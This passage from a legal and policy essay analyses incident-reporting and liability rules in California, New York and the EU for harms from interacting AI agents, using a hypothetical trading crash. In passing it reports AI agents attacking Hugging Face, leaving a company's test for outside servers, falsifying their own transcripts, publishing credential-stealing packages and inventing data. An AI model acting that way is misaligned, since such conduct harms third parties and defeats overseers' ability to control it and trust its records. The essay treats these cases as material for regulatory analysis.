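The words "single incident" probably cover a crash that lasts an hour, however many agents take part, but probably not the higher fuel prices in Germany, where drivers lost a few cents a litre in separate purchases over several years.

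Neither law defines "materially contribute". The phrase's ordinary meaning is looser than the but-for test and resembles the NESS test with a minimum size of contribution added. That minimum could matter a great deal for interaction harms, since a strict reading of "materially" would excuse all 26 mills that polluted the creek in *Warren v. Parkhurst*.

Both laws also exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. Other agents are software, so this exclusion can apply to harm from interacting agents, but only for models whose contribution was immaterial. The wording suggests that the legislators expected some reportable harms to involve several programs.

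The word "foreseeable" creates a different problem, because it makes a duty to inform depend partly on a question about fault. Authorities most need to hear about the first crash of a new kind, but a developer can most plausibly call that crash unforeseeable. Wang and Saxena's simulations should make that argument harder for developers of models used in trading.

Finally, both laws exclude any "loss of value of equity" from damage to property. The wording is general, though the legislators may have been thinking of the fall in a company's share price after bad news. The flash crash of 2010 briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars in share value, and on a plain reading none of that would count as damage to property. Losses on futures might count. An investor who sold shares at half price and never got them back could perhaps argue that the loss was money, not equity value.

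### Five firms, three developers and a $1.5 billion crash

Suppose five firms run trading agents. Two use a model from developer A, two use developer B's and one uses developer C's. When bad news arrives, all five agents sell, in line with their instructions, and the market collapses for an hour at a cost of $1.5 billion.

In the first variation, all five agents run on the same model. In the second, the agents again use three models, but the collapse also cuts off a power company's credit, and three people who depend on breathing machines at home die in the outage that follows.

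| Rule | Original crash | All agents share one model | Three people also die |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | No report, because selling is not a listed kind of conduct | No report, for the same reason | No report, unless a developer lost control of its model |
| EU, high-risk systems | No report, because trading is not a high-risk use | No report | No report |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably no report, because the loss is only financial | Probably no report | Arguably a report from each developer |

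Causation is not the main obstacle in the original crash. As in the example with four sellers, suppose the market can absorb 100 units and each agent sells 40. The five agents then sell 200. Without A's model or without B's, 120 units would still arrive, and without C's, 160 would. Both totals exceed what the market can absorb, so no developer is a but-for cause, but all three contributed under the NESS test. A court could reasonably find that all three contributed materially, because A and B each supplied the model behind 40% of the selling and C the model behind 20%. However, if C had trained its model with less than 10²⁶ operations, it would have no duty to disclose, although its agent sold as much as any of the others.

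The loss might be large enough. The total of $1.5 billion exceeds the $1 billion threshold, but if $500 million or more of it is lost share value, the remainder does not.

The American laws clearly do not cover an agent that sells shares on its owner's instructions. Such an agent is not helping to build a weapon, committing a cyberattack or a listed crime, or evading anyone's control, so a $1.5 billion loss would not be reportable even if all of it were cash. Deliberate wrongdoing might not be reportable either. Spoofing, the offence Navinder Sarao admitted, is not a listed crime, although a prosecutor might try to describe it as theft by false pretense.

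The five firms could be providers of their agents under Article 73, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but not trading shares. Even if trading were on the list, there would have to be one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A market that recovers within the hour has not suffered irreversible disruption. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft guidance also treats whether damage is permanent as relevant to whether harm to property is serious.

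The absence of any malfunction would matter less in Europe. The Act covers an "incident or malfunction", so an agent can cause a serious incident while working as intended.

Article 55 uses the same four results. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, because legislators added the rules on general-purpose models later and did not adapt the definition. "Property" in that definition appears to mean physical objects, in which case money lost in a market crash would not count, however large the sum.

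### Who would know enough to report

None of the eight companies could describe the whole event from its own records. Each firm would have its own agent's orders and reasoning and know which model it had used. If A and B ran their models on their own servers, each could in principle find two agents that decided to sell in the same hour, provided it searched its logs and could tell they were trading agents. C could find only one, or none if its model was open-weight and the firm ran it privately.

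The exchange would have all the orders but would not know which models had produced them. None of the four rules requires an exchange to report. Financial regulators would presumably investigate anyway, as they did in 2010, but they would have to ask each firm what software it was using before they could see that three models had produced the sell orders.

If all five agents share one model, causation looks much simpler. Without that model, these agents would not have sold any of the 200 units, so its developer seems to be a but-for cause. The developer could reply that the firms would otherwise have bought a competitor's model that also sold, as happened after the fake headline in Wang and Saxena's simulations. But if the developer hosts the model, it would also be the only company able to see all five agents deciding to sell. Even as the best-informed company and the one most clearly connected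 to the crash, it would not have to report, because the law does not cover that kind of event.

### Three deaths

The American threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths, and this case involved three. A single death is enough if a developer has lost control of a model, but these agents followed their instructions. Neither law defines "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that nobody controlled five agents whose combined effect nobody intended. This stretches the phrase, since the law refers to control of a model, not a market.

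The causal wording is also stricter here, because loss of control must be "causing" death, whereas a catastrophic risk requires only a material contribution. Each of the three developers could truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its model. Thompson rejected this excuse from alternative cause, but a court that applied the but-for test to "causing" would have to accept it from all three.

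The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models could lead to a different answer, because one death is enough to trigger it and the link can be indirect. On a broad reading, all three developers would have to report. But they would have a serious argument that the causal chain is too long. The sales led to a crash, which led to a credit problem, then an outage, and then the deaths. The examples of indirect harm in the draft guidance on high-risk systems involve much shorter chains. Latham & Watkins mention an AI system's mistaken medical analysis that leads to harm through a doctor's later decision, and a loan refused because of a flawed AI assessment.

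A developer would also have to find out what had happened. The power company would know about the outage and the hospitals about the deaths, but neither would have any reason to contact an AI company. Article 73 still would not cover the trading agents. If a high-risk system had also contributed to the deaths, its provider would have at most 10 days to report.

### How the European duty has worked so far

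The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of Article 55 of the EU AI Act. California's emergency office had decided that the attack was not reportable in the state, but OpenAI reported it to the EU's AI Office. LawAI doubts that the Act's definition of a serious incident, read literally, required the report, since nobody was hurt and nothing physical was damaged.

The Commission interprets "serious incident" more broadly. Its guidelines on general-purpose models and its Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, both include "serious cybersecurity breaches". Neither document binds companies or courts. But OpenAI signed the code, which requires a report if the involvement of a company's model "directly or indirectly" led to such a breach. The word "involvement" suits harms with many contributors, because a model can be involved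 without being the main cause.

OpenAI did not treat every incident the same way. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report, and notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require one. This is only one company's conduct, but it suggests that a developer can reach different conclusions about similar events when the definition is vague.

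The AI Office judged even the report on Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The EU is also investigating Anthropic, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can evidently pursue an incident once it knows about it, but its broader interpretation would not have required anyone to report the trading crash, because nobody breached a computer.

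### Whether the draft guidance assumes one system at fault

Fernández Ashman and colleagues argued in January 2026 that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 has a loophole because it assumes that only one system contributes to an incident, through one occurrence, with a simple causal link to the harm. They want the final version to recognize that several systems can interact to produce unexpected behaviour, and to cover harm that accumulates over many occurrences and harm that is not physical.

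Their examples support some of these points better than others. The flash crash and German fuel prices are clear cases of systems reacting to one another. In another example, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude to hack companies by breaking the work into tasks that each looked innocent. This is a good example of harm from many small occurrences, but a human planned it and it involved only one developer's model. In a third, a Russian network fed propaganda to several AI models, which then repeated it. Those models shared a source of bad information and need not have interacted.

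The main reply is that the Act already covers indirect causes. Nothing in "directly or indirectly" requires a system to be the only cause, or even a but-for cause, so several providers could each have to report the same incident. "Reasonable likelihood" also means that a provider does not have to wait for proof. This reply seems right on the wording of the law. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026, but the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding. If the same is true here, a court could still read Article 73 more broadly than narrow guidance does.

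Their criticism is stronger as a description of what companies would do in practice. The examples of indirect harm that Latham & Watkins report all start with one system's mistaken or discriminatory output, which a person then acts on. A provider whose agent made no mistake would find no example like its own case. Although the law can apply to several contributors, a provider would report only if it knew its own system had contributed to the harm, and none of the four sellers could have learned that from its own records.

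Sector rules could narrow the duty further. Latham & Watkins note that where equivalent reporting rules already exist, as for critical infrastructure, the draft would limit Article 73 to violations of fundamental rights and leave everything else to those rules. That avoids duplicate reports, but if AI agents in a bank, a power company and a hospital all contributed to one failure, the reports could go to three different authorities, which might all miss the connection.

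### Reports from the public

Someone other than the developer may notice a pattern first. Fernández Ashman and colleagues complain that the EU draft gives users, researchers and civil society no structured way to report. California does better on this point. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* web page of Cal OES, the state's emergency office, links to a portal where members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially. New York's law requires a similar mechanism.

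Public reports could help if a developer failed to disclose a critical safety incident. In the trading crash, an exchange could send California a detailed account of the orders, but the form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the crash would not qualify. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. A public report also does not oblige the developers to reply or hand over their logs.

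### Would broader rules produce too many reports?

Officials may reasonably fear a flood of reports if the rules cover every contributor. More than 15,000 accounts traded E-Minis around the time of the flash crash. If the owner of every program that contributed to the fall had filed a report, regulators might have received thousands, most of them about small sales that looked normal. Companies would also have a reason to report doubtful cases, since the EU can fine them for failing to report but has no obvious reason to fine them for reporting too much.

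There is little experience to test this fear against. Only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The American states have so far had the opposite problem, as Fischer and Presta found that no agent breakout had clearly met the state definition.

A report under the state laws also takes little work to write. It needs a date, a reason why the event qualifies, a short description and a note on whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena argue that when reports require so little, the law can cover more kinds of event, and governments can keep narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. They also object to making developers decide whether an event demonstrates increased catastrophic risk before they report it, because reports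 are meant to help determine that.

Duplicate reports can be useful for interaction harms. An authority would learn almost nothing from one firm's report that its agent sold 40 units, but five such reports about the same hour, naming three models, would let it see a pattern across firms and models that none of the five firms knew about. Large numbers of reports are a problem when they describe unrelated trivial events, and a threshold based on total harm, like the one for European power cuts, would exclude most of those.

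### Changes under discussion

California may soon change its definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments to SB 53, including a definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. In July 2026, *Congress moves at tech pace* described a federal bill called FRONTIER that would require reports within 72 hours and has four triggers, three of which require no harm.

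LawAI has proposed detailed amendments for California that would require developers to report an autonomous cyberattack, or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls, even if it caused no harm. Developers would also have to report substantial property damage even if it was below $1 billion. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, not only those above the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder to avoid the reporting duty by not looking for them.

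These changes would fix the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but most of them would not cover the trading crash. The proposed property-damage trigger still depends on a list of dangers (weapons, autonomous crimes, loss of control and automated AI research) that does not include selling shares on instruction. The proposal also has a broader category for any other incident that a developer believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The crash would fall under it only if a developer discovered that its model was involved and then decided that a financial loss was a matter of public safety.

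New York's law lets the new office that will receive the reports adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A financial regulator is probably more likely than an emergency office to consider trading agents, but its rules would still have to implement a law that applies to developers and does not count lost share value as damage.

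## Records, investigations and liability that do not depend on naming a culprit

US regulators responded to the flash crash without waiting for economists to agree on its cause. They ordered the exchanges to build a single record of every order for shares and options, and to pause trading in any share whose price moves too fast. Both measures work the same way whether or not anybody is at fault, so they are a useful model for AI agents. But the record has been expensive, and the pauses have caused some problems.

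### One record of every order

The SEC's staff spent months after the crash combining the exchanges' data. With the Consolidated Audit Trail, the combined record should already exist when something goes wrong.

Suppose an investor tells a broker to sell 1,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second firm, which splits it between two exchanges. Each firm and exchange gives the order its own number and reports when it received the order, where it sent it, and whether anyone changed, cancelled or filled it. The operator of the audit trail then matches these numbers from one firm to the next and assigns a single number to the whole chain. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this method a "daisy chain". It lets regulators follow the order from the investor to the final trades. They can also see cancelled orders, which they need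 for spoofing cases and which an older system still in use omits.

The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, but the system was not complete until July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges first budgeted $248 million for 2025 and, after cuts, about $156 million for 2026. Costs exceeded the estimate partly because the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. Building the system had cost more than $500 million by mid-2025, according to the law firm Katten.

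The audit trail would have saved the investigators of 2010 a lot of time, but it would not have answered all their questions. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would have omitted the E-Mini order with which the official account begins. Its timestamps are also too imprecise to show which program reacted to which. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that a proposed federal rule would let most firms' clocks differ from standard time by up to 50 milliseconds, so two firms' clocks could be 100 milliseconds apart. In 2010, orders in New York were already responding to prices in Chicago within about 8 milliseconds. The trail also records what happened to an order, but not why a program placed it or which AI model, if any, the program used.

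Critics object more to what the audit trail does contain. The original plan included investors' names, addresses and other personal details. The American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*) and has argued that collecting such details violates the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC dropped these details in stages and made the change permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer across several brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. This seems a good compromise, and it would suit AI agents too, because investigators could look for a pattern first and ask for names only if they found one.

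The other dispute is over who pays for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding order but left the system intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC had let the exchanges pass the entire cost on to brokers without updating its economic analysis. The SEC's replacement order splits the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association have also challenged that order, and twelve members of Congress, led by Senator Tom Cotton (2026), filed a brief supporting them.

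On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. The proposal could settle the dispute between exchanges and brokers, but the audit trail would then depend on Congress continuing to fund it.

### Price bands and trading halts

The audit trail can't stop a flash crash because regulators read it afterwards, though Bloomberg Law's *Market Surveillance Tool in Jeopardy After Citadel Win* (2025) describes it as a way to prevent such crashes. Price bands are designed to stop them. Since 2013, US exchanges have refused trades in a share at prices too far from its average over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% in either direction.

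Suppose a share has averaged $40, so its price band runs from $38 to $42. A wave of automated selling fills every offer to buy at $39.50, then at $39, then at $38.50. Nobody can trade below $38, so no shares can sell to a stray offer of one cent. If sellers are still waiting at $38 after 15 seconds, trading in the share stops on every exchange for five minutes, which gives people time to check whether the price makes sense. In 2010 such a band would have paused trading in Procter & Gamble long before its shares reached their lowest price.

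The band follows the price, so it stops only sudden moves. A share that fell steadily by 4% every five minutes would lose 39% in an hour without ever leaving its band. A separate rule stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The index was down about 8.6% at one point on 6 May 2010, so this rule would have halted trading during the flash crash.

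Share prices plunged at the opening on 24 August 2015, and trading halts became part of the problem. There were 1,278 halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. Those products averaged more than three halts each, or about 16 minutes without trading.

These funds depend on arbitrageurs, who compare a fund's price with the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's safeguards delayed the start of trading in nearly half of the shares the funds held. The arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' prices fell until the bands stopped them. Each safeguard worked as intended, but the delay in one set of shares removed information that traders in the funds needed. In 2010, too, firms had paused trading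 for good reasons, which left other sellers with few buyers.

Missing prices can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though all the shares it held had opened on time. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts, so the bands did not fail in general. But designers of similar pauses for AI agents should ask which other agents rely on the ones that stop.

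### Logging what agents pass to one another

AI agents have no equivalent of the audit trail. In June 2026 Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, proposed that the law should require one. She is concerned with agents that delegate. For example, a user asks company X's agent to do something, that agent hands part of the job to company Y's agent, and Y's agent calls on company Z's. The law on faulty components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts and assembled them, but here a program, not a person, chose them while it was running.

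Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log entry at every handoff, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, since even a perfect log could not be traced to anyone if the agents were anonymous. Much of the technology already exists. The software project OpenTelemetry has published a standard format for recording agents' actions, and the US standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. Srinivasan argues that the missing piece is a legal mandate.

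*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a case that suggests how such logs would help. In a public experiment, several agents shared a set of files. One of them invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The others found the file, concluded that the list had recently been corrupted, and gave up their own work to try to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. Someone who saw only the end would find a group of agents making the same mistake, but could use a log of handoffs to trace it back to the agent that made up the list and the one that made it look real.

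Cost and privacy are obvious objections. The audit trail received ten times as many records as planned, and a conversation between two agents about a medical appointment is more sensitive than an order for shares. Companies could reduce both problems by keeping their own logs and handing them over only on request.

Many interacting systems never hand anything to one another, which is a harder problem. The four sellers, the German petrol stations' pricing programs and the Spanish power plants exchanged no messages. They affected one another through a price or a voltage, so a log of handoffs would be empty. For harms like these, investigators need a record of what each system did to the market or grid they shared, like the one the Consolidated Audit Trail provides for share trading. Srinivasan's proposal would help most with chains of delegation, where the agents are working on the same task.

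### Who can act when agents cross company boundaries

The experiment with the contact list comes from the department's summary of a longer report it commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) ask who can act on each risk. They find that the answer depends mainly on how much governance the agents share, and they divide deployments into three kinds.

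| Where the agents meet | Who can act | What they can do | What is out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one company | The company | Inspect, test and stop every agent | Little, in principle |
| On a shared platform with agreed rules | The platform and its members together | Require identities, signed logs, joint tests and pauses | No member can inspect another's agents |
| On the open internet | Each company, for its own agents | Limit what its agents do and treat all others as untrusted | Nobody can issue identities to every agent or stop them all |

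Reid and colleagues want each company on a shared platform to sign its agents' logs with a cryptographic key, so that any later change, such as a company rewriting its records after an accident, can be detected. They acknowledge that a signature does not prove the record was true to begin with. In the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. Signing those transcripts afterwards would only have made it possible to detect changes to the false version.

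On the open internet, even the number of participants is uncertain. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them. If one person's agent can pose as a hundred, a regulator who sees a hundred agents selling doesn't know whether a hundred firms are reacting to one another or one firm is manipulating the market. Websites once had a similar problem proving their identity, and a free service called Let's Encrypt largely solved it by issuing certificates automatically, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents.

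There may also be nobody who can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. A stock exchange can halt its own market, but Reid and colleagues point out that no organisation has brought platform operators together to plan a joint halt. They add that an operator who triggered one might have no legal protection against companies that lost business as a result.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it identifies these gaps without saying who should fill them. Its categories also describe where agents are supposed to be. OpenAI's agents started inside one company's test, where the company could have stopped them all, and ended up on someone else's servers. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that an outsider lures off their platform, but OpenAI's agents left without help. Companies that think they are in the first row of the table should probably plan for the situation in the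 third row.

### Duties on the platform

The platform is usually the only party that can see all the agents at once, so it is a natural choice to bear a duty. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace, perhaps for electricity, with a few sellers and a great many customers' agents looking for the best deal. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it. That seller is overwhelmed by the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next seller, which raises its price in turn. Each agent is doing what its owner wants, and only the marketplace can see that they are all moving together and slow them down.

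They suggest that platforms monitor agents for correlated behaviour, pause trading when it becomes dangerous, and impose a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. A delay gives people time to step in, but if it is the same for every agent, the agents will still act together, only later. Staggering the agents' decisions, as Wang and Saxena did in their simulations, would probably work better.

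To address collusion, Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace look for sellers that repeatedly match one another's price rises and suspend them automatically. This is riskier than pausing trading during a crash. Sellers also raise prices together when their costs go up, and a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, so it has a reason not to look carefully. An outside regulator would at least have to check the results.

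A platform duty also does not help when agents interact without a platform. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, met on a message board they had improvised. But the duty would cover many of the places where agents are likely to do business, and it does not require anyone to work out which agent started the trouble.

### Reports from anyone affected, and a standing investigator

Most reporting duties depend on a developer knowing that its system was involved. Fernández Ashman and colleagues favour an alternative for the EU, in which anyone affected could report a harm and an authority would find out what the reports have in common. Reid and colleagues propose a version for shared platforms, in which members would have to tell one another about incidents, because a failure that began at one company may first become visible at another.

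Suppose 300 companies each lose $5 million in the same week because of how their purchasing agents reacted to one another. No single loss would reach the $1 billion threshold in California or New York, but the total is $1.5 billion. If even half of the companies reported their losses to an authority, with the times and the other companies involved, it could see that the losses were connected.

Victims often don't know what happened to them. Hugging Face's report would have described a single attacker, and a company that overpaid for supplies may never suspect an AI agent. Many reports would be mistaken, and the authority would need enough staff to sort through them. The reports would be most useful for deciding when to investigate, not as evidence of a cause.

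Somebody then has to investigate, and transport offers the best-known model. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, whether or not anyone suspects the airline or the manufacturer, and it can compel people to hand over evidence. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board. Europe's rules for grid failures don't depend on suspicion either, since the size of a blackout determines whether an expert panel meets.

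For AI agents, the trigger for an investigation could be the total loss, the number of people harmed or the number of companies affected. The investigator would need the power to order developers, deployers and platforms to preserve their logs on the first day, and the power to obtain those logs without negotiating. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack were invited and had neither power.

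Perhaps the best argument against a new body is that existing regulators know more about their own fields. An AI investigator would understand agents but not necessarily electricity or share trading, and financial regulators would investigate a market crash anyway. A small office with legal powers could address this by calling in specialists when needed. The grid panel drew most of its members from grid operators and regulators, and it did not need a large permanent staff. The office would still miss slow harms, such as the rise in German fuel prices, unless its threshold counted losses over months or years.

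### Who pays when nobody can single out the cause

Investigators only need to explain an accident, but victims also want compensation. Courts have long had ways to divide responsibility when several parties contributed. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the entire loss from any liable party, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. Under the alternative, each party pays only its own share.

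Suppose agents cause a $10 million loss, and a court holds developers A and B responsible for 40% each and developer C, which is bankrupt, for 20%.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $5 million | $5 million | nothing | $10 million |
| Each pays its own share | $4 million | $4 million | nothing | $8 million |

Joint and several liability protects victims when one party can't pay or can't be found, which is a serious risk with agents on the open internet. But it is hard on a large developer whose model played a small part, because victims will seek compensation from whoever has money.

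In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the claimant had developed tumours because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not prove which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

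Two differences weigh against applying *Sindell* to AI agents. In *Sindell*, only one company had made the pills that harmed the claimant, and nobody knew which. In the crash with four sellers, all four contributed, and anyone could confirm this from good records. The DES companies had also all used the same formula, so their products were equally dangerous. AI models behave differently from one another, but a rule based on market share would charge two developers with equal shares the same amount, even if one's model waits for confirmation of bad news and the other's sells at once. If records exist, it would be fairer to divide the loss according to what each agent did.

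Neither rule determines whether anyone is liable. Both divide damages among parties already responsible for them, and none of the four sellers has done anything wrong. Mukherjee and Chang suggest judging fault by features of the AI system that a court can observe. The goal it pursued would stand in for intent, what it could predict for foresight, and its safeguards for reasonable care. Safeguards are probably the most practical of the three. A court could ask why a firm's trading agent had no limit on its losses without first deciding whether that agent caused the crash, though the firm would owe damages only if the agent had contributed to it.

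The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. If several companies are liable for the same harm, they are jointly and severally liable. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

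The directive also requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people will use with the product at issue. This is promising for interaction harms because an agent that is safe alone but dangerous among others like it could count as defective. But the directive covers only injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. In the trading crash that also cut off power to three people's breathing machines, the families of those three people might have a claim, but the investors would not.

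California took a smaller step with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still dispute causation and point to the fault of others. A developer in the trading crash, for example, could not blame its model's autonomy, but could still argue that the market would have collapsed without the model. Srinivasan adds that when three companies' agents interact, the law does not specify how to divide liability among the companies. She suggests joint and several liability, division by fault, or a presumption that the developer of the agent that delegated the work is mainly responsible. That presumption would not help in a market, where no agent is in charge.

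### Why the first company to report may pay the most

Shared liability can discourage developers from reporting their part in a harm. Suppose a crash costs its victims $100 million, and a developer knows from its logs that its model was responsible for about 20% of the selling. The other developers are bankrupt or unknown. If the developer says nothing, the victims have a 10% chance of tracing the crash to its model and winning. If it reports, the chance rises to 60%.

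| Rule | Expected payment if silent | Expected payment if it reports | Cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $2 million | $12 million | $10 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $60 million | $50 million |

The probabilities are invented, but California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million, far below the cost of reporting under either rule. Joint and several liability makes the problem five times worse in this example, because the only developer victims can identify has to pay every developer's share of the damages.

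Higher fines would help only with companies that expect to be caught. The other approach is to make reporting safer. Under US law, people suing for damages after an air accident can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's own reports as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would prevent victims from quoting a developer's report against the developer in court. The European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing protects companies less, because claimants can still use what the report contains.

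Protection of this kind has a drawback, since victims may need the information most. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the logs and other records behind it, which a court could still order the developer to produce. Reporting promptly would then not hurt the developer in court, and the developer could not hide evidence by putting it in a report. But victims would still learn from a public report whom to sue, so the authority might have to keep the developer's name confidential until it had heard from the other contributors.
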